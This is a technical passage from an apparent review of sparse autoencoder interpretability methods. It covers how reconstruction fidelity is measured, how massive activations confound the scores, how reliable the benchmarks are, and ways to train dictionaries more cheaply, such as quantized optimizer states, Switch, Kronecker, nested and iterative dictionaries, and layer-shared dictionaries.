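The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Researchers compute loss(x̂) by replacing the activation with its reconstruction partway through the forward pass and then completing the pass.

**Agreement under intervention** compares the effects of changes. Let Δᵢ be the effect of an intervention on the original model's output, such as swapping Texas for California, and let Δ̂ᵢ be the effect that the compressed representation predicts. Papers score this in different ways, and a simple one is

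agreement = 1 − Σ(Δᵢ − Δ̂ᵢ)² / ΣΔᵢ²

which is 1 if every prediction is right and 0 if the predictions are no better than assuming that nothing will happen.

**Explanatory fidelity** is about what the researcher concludes:

explanatory fidelity = (questions answered correctly from both) / (questions answered correctly from full activations)

One such question is whether the model uses Texas as an intermediate step to connect Dallas to Austin. The formula is hard to use because somebody has to know the right answers to these questions.

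These measures are listed from least to most effort. Unexplained variance requires only stored activations, added loss requires new forward passes, interventions require many more, and explanatory fidelity requires people and a case where the truth is known. Unsurprisingly, papers mostly report the ones that take less effort.

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction between behavioural and explanatory faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. Both depend on the data, so an explanation might hold for ordinary text and fail on interventions. They suggest choosing an acceptable level of error and then looking for the simplest explanation that stays within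 it. The choice of error measure then matters, because a tolerance of 5% on unexplained variance may allow a very large error on another measure. For instance, an average over tokens can hide failures that low precision may cause on rare tokens.

### The same error in different places

The Gemma Scope dictionaries for the residual stream leave about as much variance unexplained as those for attention and MLP outputs, but Lieberum and colleagues found that the added loss was consistently higher for the residual stream. They suspect this is because all communication between earlier and later layers passes through the stream, while a single block adds only a little to it.

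Suppose an MLP block's output has a tenth of the variance of the residual stream. If a reconstruction misses 20% of the output's variance, the error equals 2% of the stream's variance. If a reconstruction of the stream itself misses 20%, the error is ten times as large, and it is passed to every later layer. So researchers can't use unexplained variance to compare how much of the model's behaviour survives reconstruction at different sites.

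Even at one site, the same reconstruction error can add different amounts of loss. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) compared several SAE designs on GPT-2 small, all with 128 active latents. For a given reconstruction error, TopK SAEs added less loss than the others. When only the width of a TopK SAE changed, added loss rose smoothly with reconstruction error. Reconstruction error is therefore a reasonable guide to added loss within one design and one site.

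### When one direction dominates the score

Some tokens, often the first in a text, have a few values vastly larger than the rest, called massive activations. Early MLP blocks produce them, and they cause later layers to attend to those tokens. They can be so large that nearly all the variance in the data lies along one direction, the first principal component. If 99.9% of the variance lies there, a dictionary that reproduces only this direction explains 99.9% of the variance.

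Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much this matters. If w is the share of variance along the dominant direction, then

U_total = w × U_dominant + (1 − w) × U_rest

where each U is an unexplained variance. Dictionaries reproduce the dominant direction almost exactly, so U_dominant is close to zero and

U_rest ≈ U_total / (1 − w)

Their dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance in all other directions. The usual score understated this error by a factor of about 890. For Gemma 2 2B, w was 0.78, so a reported error of 5% would mean missing about 23% of the variance in the other directions.

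The size of the distortion depends on how a dictionary's developers prepared their data. Delisle and Tan found a median ratio between U_rest and U_total of only 1.02 to 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries. A likely reason for Gemma Scope's low ratio is that Lieberum and colleagues left out special tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text. The ratio was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 for Qwen Scope, a set of dictionaries for Alibaba's models. Qwen Scope's developers had removed extreme activations before training, and when Delisle and Tan also removed the most extreme 0.8% or so, the ratio fell to about 1.03. Two teams could therefore publish very different scores for the same dictionary because they counted different tokens.

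Massive activations also distort a common test of which latents matter most, in which researchers set each latent to zero and measure how much worse the model predicts text. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 highest-ranked latents had no counterpart in a second dictionary trained on the same data from a different random seed, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random. Delisle and Tan explain this by the many ways to build the dominant direction out of several latents that each point partly elsewhere. The stray parts cancel when all these latents are present, but not when one is removed. The resulting loss in prediction comes from how the dictionary happened to divide up one direction, so the removed latent need not represent anything the model uses.

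Their remedy is to subtract the dominant direction, train the SAE on what remains, and add the direction back afterwards, since the model needs it. In the affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 latents then recurred in other runs, and the added loss fell by up to 44%. Anyone who already has a dictionary can instead leave out of the ranking the latents that partly line up with the dominant direction, which requires no new training. In one test, the researchers changed a few top-ranked latents in Pythia-1.4B to try to make it switch between "is" and "are" without reacting to changes in other nouns. This worked 32% of the time with the corrected ranking and never with the original.

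### Ten times less compute for GPT-4

Added loss is hard to judge on its own. Is 0.2 a lot? One popular answer is to compare it with the damage from deleting the activation altogether:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss(x̂) − loss(x)) / (loss(0) − loss(x))

In 2024, OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* announced a dictionary with 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4's residual stream. The dictionary scored 98.2% on this measure. However, Gao and colleagues calculated that GPT-4, with the reconstructions in place, predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

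The two figures are compatible because setting the residual stream to zero removes nearly everything the model has computed so far, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Suppose the normal loss is 2 and zeroing the stream raises it to 12. A dictionary that recovers 98.2% of the difference still adds 0.18 to the loss. That is small next to 10, but a developer may need several times as much training compute to lower the loss by that much.

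GPT-4 is an old model, and its dictionary doesn't show what current methods could do. Newer results are hard to put on the same scale because the calculation requires a series of smaller models with known training compute. Delisle and Tan's 44% reduction in added loss is a considerable improvement, but it can't be translated into a share of training compute. The GPT-4 result is still a useful warning about loss recovered, because a dictionary that captures most of what a weak model can do might lose exactly what distinguishes a strong one.

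### The right output by the wrong route

A stand-in can have no added loss and still work differently from the model. Added loss can't be used to judge the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, because their error terms make the output match by construction. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting, where many algorithms put a list in the same order, so no one can tell from the sorted list which algorithm produced it.

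*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small artificial model whose true circuit is known. The model computes its answer in several successive steps, but the cross-layer transcoder replaced them with a sum of single steps that gave the same behaviour. It can do this because its latents may write directly to all later layers.

In the Dallas sentence, this would mean that the model goes from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, while the transcoder goes straight from Dallas to Austin. Their outputs match on every ordinary sentence about a city in Texas. But if a researcher leaves Dallas in place and swaps the model's representation of Texas for that of California, the model's answer changes to Sacramento, while the transcoder predicts no change because nothing in it depends on the state. Agreement under intervention therefore needs its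 own measure. The shortcuts that Lindsey and colleagues found in the Dallas graph are also harder to interpret, because a shortcut could belong to the model or only to the transcoder. The demonstration used a toy model, so how often this happens in real language models is an open question.

### Good explanations of random networks

Because explanatory fidelity is hard to measure, researchers often use the scores that language models give to descriptions of latents. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether these scores differ between trained models and models with random weights. They randomized the weights of Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, keeping the numbers similar in size. Then they trained SAEs on the activations, had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 latents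 from each, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens.

In the larger models, the random versions scored about as well as the trained ones, and their reconstructions were often about as good. In the smallest models, the random versions did worse. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random embedding for each occurrence of a token. The descriptions of those latents scored little better than chance, so the scores do distinguish some latents from others.

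They seem to measure whether a latent responds to something simple. A random network still passes on information about which token it has received, and an SAE can find latents that respond to a single word. "This latent responds to the word *stop*" is then a correct description, but it can't show what the model has learned, because a random network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates trained models from random ones, which is how widely a latent's activity is spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if latents there stand for more abstract ideas, while latents in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

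In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and randomised part of the dictionary. One version had fixed random decoder directions, another had a fixed random encoder, and a third had decoder directions that could move only a limited distance from their random starting points. On Gemma 2 2B, these partly random dictionaries came close to normal ones on interpretability (0.87 for partly random, 0.90 for normal), on finding concepts with a few latents (0.69 and 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 and 0.72). The result is less damning for the third version, because its directions could still learn a lot. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which leaves room for a learned part up to three quarters as large as the random one, in a space with 2,304 dimensions. Still, good scores on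 these benchmarks can't establish that a normal dictionary has found the model's own concepts, because partly random dictionaries score about as well.

A more direct test uses artificial activations, whose true components are known. Korznikov and colleagues built activations of 100 numbers, each combining about 20 of 3,200 directions. Some directions were much more common than others. Four types of SAE all explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a variant that sets the number of active latents per batch instead of per token, explained 67% of the variance and found 3 of the 3,200 directions. Directions in real activations may be easier or harder to recover, but the experiment shows that good reconstruction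 does not guarantee correct latents.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined SAEBench, the most widely used collection of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders. One of its tests trains a deliberately biased probe, for example on data in which all doctors are men, then zeroes the latents most closely associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. With 500 latents zeroed, dictionaries scored worse the longer they had trained, so an untrained dictionary would score best. The benchmarks gave mostly consistent rankings of very different dictionaries, but for four similar ones the average correlation between rankings was 0.08, so the apparent winner depended almost entirely on the choice of benchmark. The most reliable test used simple probes on 113 datasets, up from 5 in an older version, but it still had difficulty separating similar dictionaries.

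## Training dictionaries with fewer bits and fewer parameters

A benchmark that can't separate similar dictionaries also can't show whether training them with fewer computing resources makes them worse. Goodfire's *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* describes a clear case. Goodfire trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on 500 million tokens each, at one layer of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B. It compared eleven recipes, ranging from 32 bits for every number to 4 bits for some numbers. Most of the lower-precision recipes did as well as the full 32-bit recipe on the usual benchmark, but some were more than 20 times worse on a small class of unusual tokens.

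### What fills the memory during training

Besides the weights of the dictionary, training has to store whatever the optimizer needs. The optimizer is the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the weights, and Goodfire used the common one, Adam. For every weight w with gradient g, Adam keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

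Leaving out some small corrections, it then changes the weight by

w ← w − α · m / √v

where α sets the size of the steps. The averages m and v are the optimizer state. At 32 bits each, they take up 8 bytes per weight, twice as much as the weight itself. *Effective Quantization of Muon Optimizer States* (2025) gives 64 gigabytes for a language model with 8 billion parameters, which is most of an H100's memory. A dictionary with 1,048,576 latents for Gemma 2 2B has 4.83 billion weights. Its optimizer state would take 39 gigabytes, and its weights and gradients another 39.

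Storing the averages in 8 bits cuts the state from 39 gigabytes to about 10. According to *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, the usual method divides the numbers into blocks and rounds each block on its own scale. The survey warns that the rounding errors can interact with rare large updates.

Rounding can also make small updates vanish. Suppose a weight is about 0.3, in a 16-bit format whose neighbouring values are 0.002 apart at that size, and Adam wants to add 0.0003. Rounding to the nearest value gives the old weight back, and a thousand such updates in a row would change nothing. Stochastic rounding instead picks one of the two neighbouring values at random:

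P(round up) = (x − x_low) / (x_high − x_low)

Here the weight moves up by 0.002 about 15% of the time, so on average it changes by the right amount. Ozkara, Yu and Park (2025), in *Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training*, trained language models with up to 6.7 billion parameters this way, using 16 bits throughout. The models predicted text better than those trained with the usual mixture of 16 and 32 bits, and training used 30% less memory. Training needed larger steps than usual, because when updates are very small, a weight goes a long time without changing.

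### Good averages, bad first tokens

Goodfire left the tokens at the start of each sequence out of the training data, then tested each recipe on them. These tokens have the massive activations described earlier, which in samples of two million tokens were 14 times as large as an ordinary activation in Gemma and 55 times as large in Qwen. The table gives each recipe's reconstruction error on these tokens in Gemma, relative to training in full precision, and the memory it needs for a much wider dictionary.

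| Weights | Optimizer state | Error on first tokens | Peak memory, 1,048,576 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 32-bit | 1.0 | does not fit |
| 16-bit | 16-bit | 1.2 | 54.4 GiB |
| 16-bit | 8-bit integers, stochastic rounding | 2.1 | 45.5 GiB |
| 16-bit | 8-bit integers | 23.5 | 45.5 GiB |
| 16-bit | 4-bit integers | 24.4 | 77.3 GiB |
| 16-bit | 8-bit floating point | 65.7 | 45.5 GiB |

Using fewer bits for the weights and the multiplications costs almost nothing. With 16-bit weights and a 32-bit optimizer state the error was 0.99 times that of full precision, and with 8-bit multiplications it was between 0.98 and 1.05 times. The damage comes from the optimizer state, once it has fewer than 16 bits. (The 4-bit recipe needs more memory than the 8-bit ones because the software expands both averages to 32 bits at every update.)

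Large activations, rather than unfamiliar ones, seem to be the cause. Goodfire had also left out a class of tokens with smaller activations than usual, and every recipe came within 24% of full precision on those tokens. In Qwen, the 8-bit state made the error on first tokens 5.6 times as large, a smaller increase than in Gemma even though Qwen's first tokens are more extreme.

None of this shows up in SAEBench's 113 probing tasks. With an 8-bit optimizer state, the average AUROC changed by −0.0027 on Gemma and −0.0015 on Qwen, while full-precision runs that differed only in random seed varied by 0.0056 and 0.0040. A test of steering Gemma through the latents also found no clear difference. Only the 4-bit state measurably lowered the probing scores on both models. But Goodfire also found that two runs with the same settings could differ by 0.0084, mostly because of how the probes were fitted,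 so these results don't rule out a small loss from the 8-bit state.

Someone who only looks at which latents are active on ordinary words may never notice an error on first tokens. The error matters more when every activation in a text is replaced with its reconstruction, because later tokens attend heavily to the first one. Full-precision dictionaries can also reconstruct first tokens poorly. As the width of one grew from 32,768 to 131,072 latents, its error on first tokens rose from 2.8 to 17 times its error on ordinary tokens.

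Stochastic rounding added about 1.6% to the time per step and no memory, so there is little reason to use an 8-bit state without it. FlashOptim (Blalock, 2026) is another remedy, which reshapes the numbers before rounding so that 8 bits represent them more accurately. It cuts memory per parameter by more than half without making the trained models worse, but Goodfire's recipes did not include it.

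### A sparsity setting that drifts

An 8-bit optimizer state also raised L0 in SAEs that learn a threshold for each latent, as Gemma Scope's do, and stochastic rounding didn't fix this. Goodfire trained three of these SAEs with the same sparsity setting. L0 ended at 17 with full precision, 70 with an 8-bit optimizer state, and 86 when stochastic rounding was added. The difference didn't show up in the training loss. A comparison of the three SAEs would mostly reflect their different L0 values.

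With the 8-bit optimizer state, each step changed the thresholds about 13 times less than with the full-precision state, so they stayed too low and let too many latents through. In a shorter test with a single seed, keeping 32 bits for the optimizer state of the thresholds alone brought L0 down to 27, compared with 20 in full precision and 331 with 8 bits throughout. This adds almost no memory, because a dictionary has only one threshold per latent, compared with thousands of weights.

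### A million latents on one GPU

With the 8-bit state, Goodfire trained a dictionary with 1,048,576 latents on a single H100, which also held Gemma 2 2B to supply the activations. Memory use peaked at 56.5 GiB, and each step of 4,096 tokens took 0.78 seconds. At that speed, training on 500 million tokens would take about 27 hours.

Recomputation accounts for half the gain. It discards the largest intermediate results of a step and calculates them again in pieces when training needs them, which halved memory use and made steps 30% to 40% slower. With recomputation alone, full precision reached 524,288 latents, and lower precision then doubled that number. Lower precision gave no gain at first because a few small quantities that Goodfire kept at 32 bits as a precaution caused the largest block of numbers to be converted to 32 bits too, so every recipe ran out of memory at the same width.

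The million-latent run lasted 200 steps, or about 819,000 tokens, fewer than the number of latents. It shows that a dictionary of this size can be trained on one GPU, but it doesn't establish the dictionary's quality, which Goodfire measured only up to 524,288 latents.

When memory is short, Goodfire recommends 16-bit weights and an 8-bit state with stochastic rounding, but full precision for the state of any thresholds. A 16-bit state may be better where it fits. At a million latents it needs only 9 GiB more than the 8-bit state, which should still leave room for Gemma on the same GPU. Its error on first tokens was 1.2 times that of full precision, compared with 2.1 times for the 8-bit state, though the 1.2 figure comes from a single run.

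### Sending each activation to one small dictionary

Fewer bits make each multiplication cheaper but leave their number unchanged. Sparse kernels already skip most of the decoder's work. The encoder can't skip anything, because it has to calculate every latent to find out which ones are active. In 2024, Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, borrowed an answer from mixture-of-experts language models. A Switch SAE divides its M latents among N small SAEs, called experts, and uses only one of them for each activation:

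1. A router multiplies the activation by a small matrix to get a probability for each expert, p(x) = softmax(W_router(x − b_router)).
2. The most probable expert i encodes the activation, keeps its K largest latents and decodes them, which gives Eᵢ(x − b).
3. The output is x̂ = pᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x − b) + b. Multiplying by pᵢ lets training adjust the router along with the experts.

An extra loss term, N · Σ fᵢPᵢ, encourages the router to use all experts equally. Here fᵢ is the share of activations sent to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router assigns to that expert.

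An ordinary SAE takes 12nM FLOPs per token to train, where n is the length of the activation. A Switch SAE takes

6 × (nN + 2nM/N)

For GPT-2 small and 24,576 latents, using 16 experts reduces the computation from 226 million operations to 14 million. Using 128 experts reduces it to 2.4 million, which is 96 times fewer than the original. Mudide and colleagues report a reduction of up to 128 times, but they leave out the router, which accounts for a quarter of the operations when there are 128 experts.

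On GPT-2 small, Switch SAEs often reached the same reconstruction error as TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the computing, but they needed more latents. When both had 65,536 latents, an eight-expert Switch SAE for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B left 4.5% of the variance unexplained, compared with 3.9% for TopK. The gap was much larger for the outputs of MLP blocks. At one early layer of GPT-2, loss recovered fell from 89% to 70%.

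Mudide and colleagues blame duplicate latents for this. Suppose the router sends sentences about geography to one expert and sentences about sport to another. Texas comes up in both, so both experts need a latent for it. In their Switch SAEs, 5% to 10% of latents had a near copy, while ordinary TopK SAEs had almost none. A researcher who sets one Texas latent to zero to see whether the model still outputs "Austin" would miss the other copy, and might conclude that Texas matters only in some sentences. The paper mentions that duplicates could complicate circuit analysis and steering, but it doesn't test either.

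Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Redundancy*, use several experts for each activation and keep the K largest latents across all of them. They also exaggerate the differences between an expert's latents by moving each latent's encoder weights further from the expert's average. They report 24% less reconstruction error than earlier expert SAEs and 99% less redundancy. In their comparison, Switch SAEs did not beat TopK with the same amount of computing, which seems to contradict Mudide and colleagues. The difference may be due to expert size, since their Switch experts had 768 latents each, as many as there are numbers in a GPT-2 activation, while Mudide and colleagues used experts with 24,576 latents each when they matched the computing of Switch and TopK SAEs. Results for such small experts are weak evidence about dictionaries with hundreds of thousands of latents.

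### Building latents from pairs

KronSAE, which Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced, makes the encoder smaller by combining its outputs. The encoder calculates a modest number of pre-latents and arranges them in h groups, called heads. Each head has m pre-latents of one kind, u₁ to u_m, and n′ of another, v₁ to v_n′. Every pair gives one latent:

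z_ij = √(uᵢ · vⱼ) if uᵢ and vⱼ are both positive, and 0 otherwise

The usual TopK step then keeps the largest of these. A latent can be active only if both of its pre-latents are, as in a logical AND. The square root keeps the values similar in size to those of the pre-latents.

There are h × m × n′ latents but only h × (m + n′) pre-latents, so the work of the encoder shrinks to a fraction

(m + n′) / (m × n′)

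of its former amount. With m = n′ = 4, a dictionary of 16,384 latents has 1,024 heads and 8,192 pre-latents, and the encoder does half the work. The decoder keeps a separate direction for every latent. The whole dictionary is therefore only a quarter smaller, and training gets close to half the cost only if sparse kernels have already made the decoder cheap.

On Gemma 2 2B and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, reducing the encoder's FLOPs by more than 40% lowered explained variance by less than 1%. The method also works inside Switch SAEs and nested dictionaries. It works less well with learned thresholds, where explained variance fell from 81% to 79% at an L0 of 32.

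In one head of their Gemma dictionary, a pre-latent responded to three unrelated things: the suffix "-like", compass directions and spiritual ideas. Paired with a pre-latent for regions, it produced a latent for directional terms in geography. Paired with one for spirituality, it produced a latent for consciousness and metaphysics. But paired with one for specific names and abbreviations, it produced a latent for steroids and hormones, which would be hard to guess from either description. So researchers can't rely on the labels of two pre-latents to work out what the resulting latent means.

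Kurochkin and colleagues also found less absorption in KronSAE. Absorption is a fault in which a broad latent fails to activate where it should because a narrower one activates instead. For example, a latent for words that start with L may not activate on "lion" because a lion latent does. Descriptions of KronSAE's latents also scored better in detection and fuzzing. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because KronSAE's latents responded to a narrower range of tokens than TopK's, and Heap and colleagues found that such latents can score well even in random networks.

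### Dictionaries that can be cut to size

Developers often train several widths of the same dictionary, because nobody knows beforehand which will be most useful. A nested or Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian dolls, provides all of them in a single run. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defines a series of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … and requires the first m₁ latents to reconstruct the activation alone, then the first m₂, and so on. The loss adds up the errors:

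L = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents. The early latents have to be useful without the rest, so they tend to represent broad and common concepts, while later ones add detail.

Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared this with a method that needs no special training. It sorts the latents of a finished TopK SAE by their average squared activity and keeps as many from the top as the user wants. Reordering the latents does not change an ordinary SAE's output.

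The experiment used widths of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 on an early layer of Gemma 2 2B. Each step of nested training took about 1.25 times as long as a step for the largest SAE alone. Separate SAEs at the three widths would have 114,688 latents in total, so if training time grows in proportion to width, nested training takes about 70% as long as training all three separately.

Nested SAEs reconstructed activations better than sorted ones when both were cut to the same size, but keeping the top half of a sorted dictionary worked about as well as training a new one of that width. Deeper cuts lost more, and a dictionary cut to 16,384 latents was better when it came from one with 32,768 latents than from one with 65,536. Peter and Søgaard think this is because wide dictionaries split a concept into several narrow latents. If a narrow dictionary has one latent for Texas, a wide one might have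 separate latents for Texan cities, politics and football, each with too little activity to rank near the top.

Their nested latents were somewhat harder to describe than those of plain TopK SAEs. When a language model used the descriptions to predict the latents' activity, the average correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.74 for the innermost latents and 0.57 for the outermost. They trained on 50 million tokens, far fewer than are used for a typical Gemma Scope dictionary, so longer training could change the comparison. Sorting and cutting an existing wide dictionary is an obvious first thing to try, since it takes one pass over a sample of text.

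Nesting doesn't make the latents reproducible, however. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that a second run may find different latents.

### What a single pass skips

All the SAEs so far share one shortcut. For a fixed set of directions, the best latents for an activation x are the solution of a small optimization problem, called sparse coding:

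minimise ½‖x − W_dec a − b‖² + λ Σ aⱼ, with every aⱼ ≥ 0

where a is the list of latents. An SAE doesn't solve this problem. Its encoder learns to guess the solution from one matrix multiplication, and *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) accordingly defines an SAE as an approximation to sparse coding. The difference in quality between the guess and the best solution is the amortization gap. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an encoder of this simple form can't close the gap completely.

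Because the encoder calculates each latent separately, it can activate a latent whose feature is absent. Suppose the directions for Texas and Oklahoma have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.5, and an activation is exactly 2 times the Texas direction. An encoder that takes the dot product of the activation with each direction gets 2 for Texas and 1 for Oklahoma, although the Oklahoma feature is absent. A threshold high enough to remove the false 1 would also remove a real Oklahoma feature of the same strength.

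An iterative solver can tell the two cases apart, because it keeps checking what its current answer fails to explain. Each round makes the change

a ← max(0, a − η W_decᵀ(W_dec a + b − x) − ηλ)

where η is the size of the step. In the example, with a step of 2/3 and a negligible λ, the first round gives 1.33 for Texas and 0.67 for Oklahoma. Together these overshoot in the Oklahoma direction, so the next round gives 1.56 and 0.44, then 1.70 and 0.30, and the values approach 2 and 0.

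### Paying for the iterations

In October 2026, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, presented ConSDL, which drops the encoder and solves the problem for every activation, during training as well as afterwards. A training step has three parts:

1. Starting from zero, the program runs 30 rounds of FISTA, a faster version of the update above that carries over some momentum from round to round.
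2. The penalty λ makes all the latents a little too small. The program therefore keeps the list of active latents and adjusts their values again without the penalty, usually in five rounds.
3. With these values fixed, it updates the directions to reduce the reconstruction error. An extra penalty pushes apart directions that are very similar and active on the same token.

The aim is for separate training runs to learn similar latents, since many latents of an ordinary SAE have no counterpart in a second run. Choi and colleagues measure agreement by matching the latents of two runs one-to-one and averaging the cosine similarity of the matched directions. They also calculate how closely the activity of matched latents correlates over many inputs.

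The first tests used artificial activations, whose true directions are known. Solving for the latents after training helped an ordinary SAE only if its directions were already good. For a TopK SAE with 3,072 latents, the correlation with the true values rose from 0.86 to 0.95. With 12,288 latents, the SAE had found the wrong directions, and the correlation stayed at 0.02. ConSDL, which also uses the better values to learn the directions, recovered nearly everything in all 16 settings.

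On real activations from GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and two image models, similarity between runs averaged 0.84 and correlation averaged 0.78. These figures are 18% and 36% higher than the averages for six types of SAE, but only 2% and 13% higher than the best type on each measure. Scores on the 113 probing tasks were about the same as for ordinary SAEs.

Duplicate latents can inflate agreement between runs. Without the penalty on similar directions, ConSDL agreed slightly better between runs on Pythia (0.84 instead of 0.81), but about a quarter of its 12,288 latents were near copies of each other. Two runs could also agree because they made the same mistake. In the artificial tests, though, methods that agreed more between runs also tended to come closer to the true directions, with a correlation of 0.90.

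For Pythia and 12,288 latents, the costs per token on an H100 were:

| | TopK | ConSDL |
|---|---|---|
| Training, time | 1.05 µs | 10.45 µs |
| Training, FLOPs | 113 million | 1,397 million |
| Use after training, time | 0.37 µs | 8.22 µs |
| Use after training, FLOPs | 19 million | 1,302 million |

Training on 500 million tokens therefore takes about an hour and a half instead of nine minutes, not counting the time to run Pythia. Almost anyone can afford that much computing time. The increase would matter more for a larger model. At the same ratio, training 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B would go from 5.6 billion to about 70 billion FLOPs per token, nearly four times what it takes to run the model. Choi and colleagues did not test language models with billions of parameters, so it isn't known whether 30 rounds would be enough for them or whether the gains would last.

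With the compute needed to train one ConSDL dictionary, a researcher could instead train about ten TopK dictionaries from different seeds and keep only the latents that recur. This would filter out unstable latents but wouldn't find latents that ordinary training misses. On one of the image models, about 9,000 ConSDL latents recurred across three runs, compared with 4,000 for an older type of SAE of the same width.

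## Reusing findings across layers, fine-tuned versions and model sizes

Researchers can also save computation by training fewer dictionaries and using each one in more places, such as several layers, the chat version of the model it was trained on, or a larger model. This reuse assumes that findings from one place hold in another. Good reconstruction in the new place is only a first check, because some latents may respond to different text there or affect the output differently.

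### One dictionary for several layers

Each layer usually adds only a little to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers have similar activations. *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) uses this similarity to train one dictionary for a group of similar layers.

They measure similarity by the angle between a token's activations at two layers, averaged over 10 million tokens. An SAE represents concepts as directions, so activations that point the same way tend to activate the same latents. At first every layer is a group of its own. The program then repeatedly merges the two groups whose least similar layers are closest to each other, until G groups remain. To choose G, Ghilardi and colleagues calculate

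AMAD(G) = (1/G) Σ D_g

where D_g is the largest angle between any two layers in group g. They take the smallest G that keeps this average below 0.2, on a scale from 0 for the same direction to 1 for opposite directions. Above that value, reconstruction got worse quickly.

During training, each token supplies an activation from one randomly chosen layer in the group. A dictionary for three layers is therefore trained on as many activations as an ordinary one (1 billion in these experiments), but only a third come from each layer.

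If A is the computing needed to run the model over the training text and T is the computing needed to train one dictionary, a model with L layers needs

one dictionary per layer: A + LT

one dictionary per group: A + GT

Pythia 1B has 16 layers, which the method sorts into 6 groups. The totals that Ghilardi and colleagues report imply that A is about 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs and T about 0.67 × 10¹⁸. In units of 10¹⁸ FLOPs, this gives

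1.74 + 16 × 0.67 ≈ 12.5

1.74 + 6 × 0.67 ≈ 5.8

which is a saving of 54%. The saving was 53% for Pythia 410M and 43% for Pythia 160M. The last layer behaves differently from the rest and needs a separate dictionary. If that one comes on top of the six, the saving for Pythia 1B is 48%.

Grouping saves less when running the model takes a larger share of the computing. If 14 groups were enough for the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, grouping would save 62% of the computing for dictionaries with 131,072 latents but only 41% for dictionaries with 16,384.

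Ghilardi and colleagues compared their groups with evenly spaced groups and with a separate, smaller dictionary for each layer, using the same amount of computing for all three. Added loss here is a percentage of the model's normal loss.

| Measure and method | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained variance, groups chosen by angle | 10.8% | 13.8% | 18.2% |
| Unexplained variance, evenly spaced groups | 11.4% | 14.5% | 18.9% |
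| Unexplained variance, smaller dictionaries | 11.5% | 14.6% | 18.8% |
| Added loss, groups chosen by angle | 6.0% | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Added loss, evenly spaced groups | 5.4% | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| Added loss, smaller dictionaries | 7.4% | 7.1% | 8.1% |

Sharing a dictionary between layers clearly adds less loss than shrinking it. Grouping the layers by angle makes much less difference, and in Pythia 160M evenly spaced groups added less loss than groups chosen by angle. Giving every layer its own full-size dictionary took about twice the compute and left roughly 1.5 percentage points less of the variance unexplained than sharing dictionaries within groups. Using a single dictionary for all layers gave the worst results.

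Grouping also leaves fewer latents to label. Six dictionaries for Pythia 1B have about 197,000 latents, compared with 524,000 for sixteen. In a sample of 64 latents per dictionary, language models described the shared latents about as well as ordinary ones. Individual latents were usually most active at one layer and somewhat active at its neighbours. With a shared dictionary, a researcher could follow a Texas latent from layer to layer without matching latents from different dictionaries. But Ghilardi and colleagues didn't test whether changing a shared latent has the same effect at each layer of its group. It may not, because a change at an earlier layer passes through more of the model before it reaches the output.

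### From a base model to its chat version

Most Gemma Scope dictionaries describe base models, which have only learned to predict text. Companies turn a base model into a chat model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as conversations. To test whether the chat model needs its own dictionaries, Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries on three layers of the Gemma 2 9B chat model. They had this model answer 1,024 prompts, then replaced its activations with reconstructions from each set of dictionaries. The base dictionaries added almost as little loss as the chat dictionaries.

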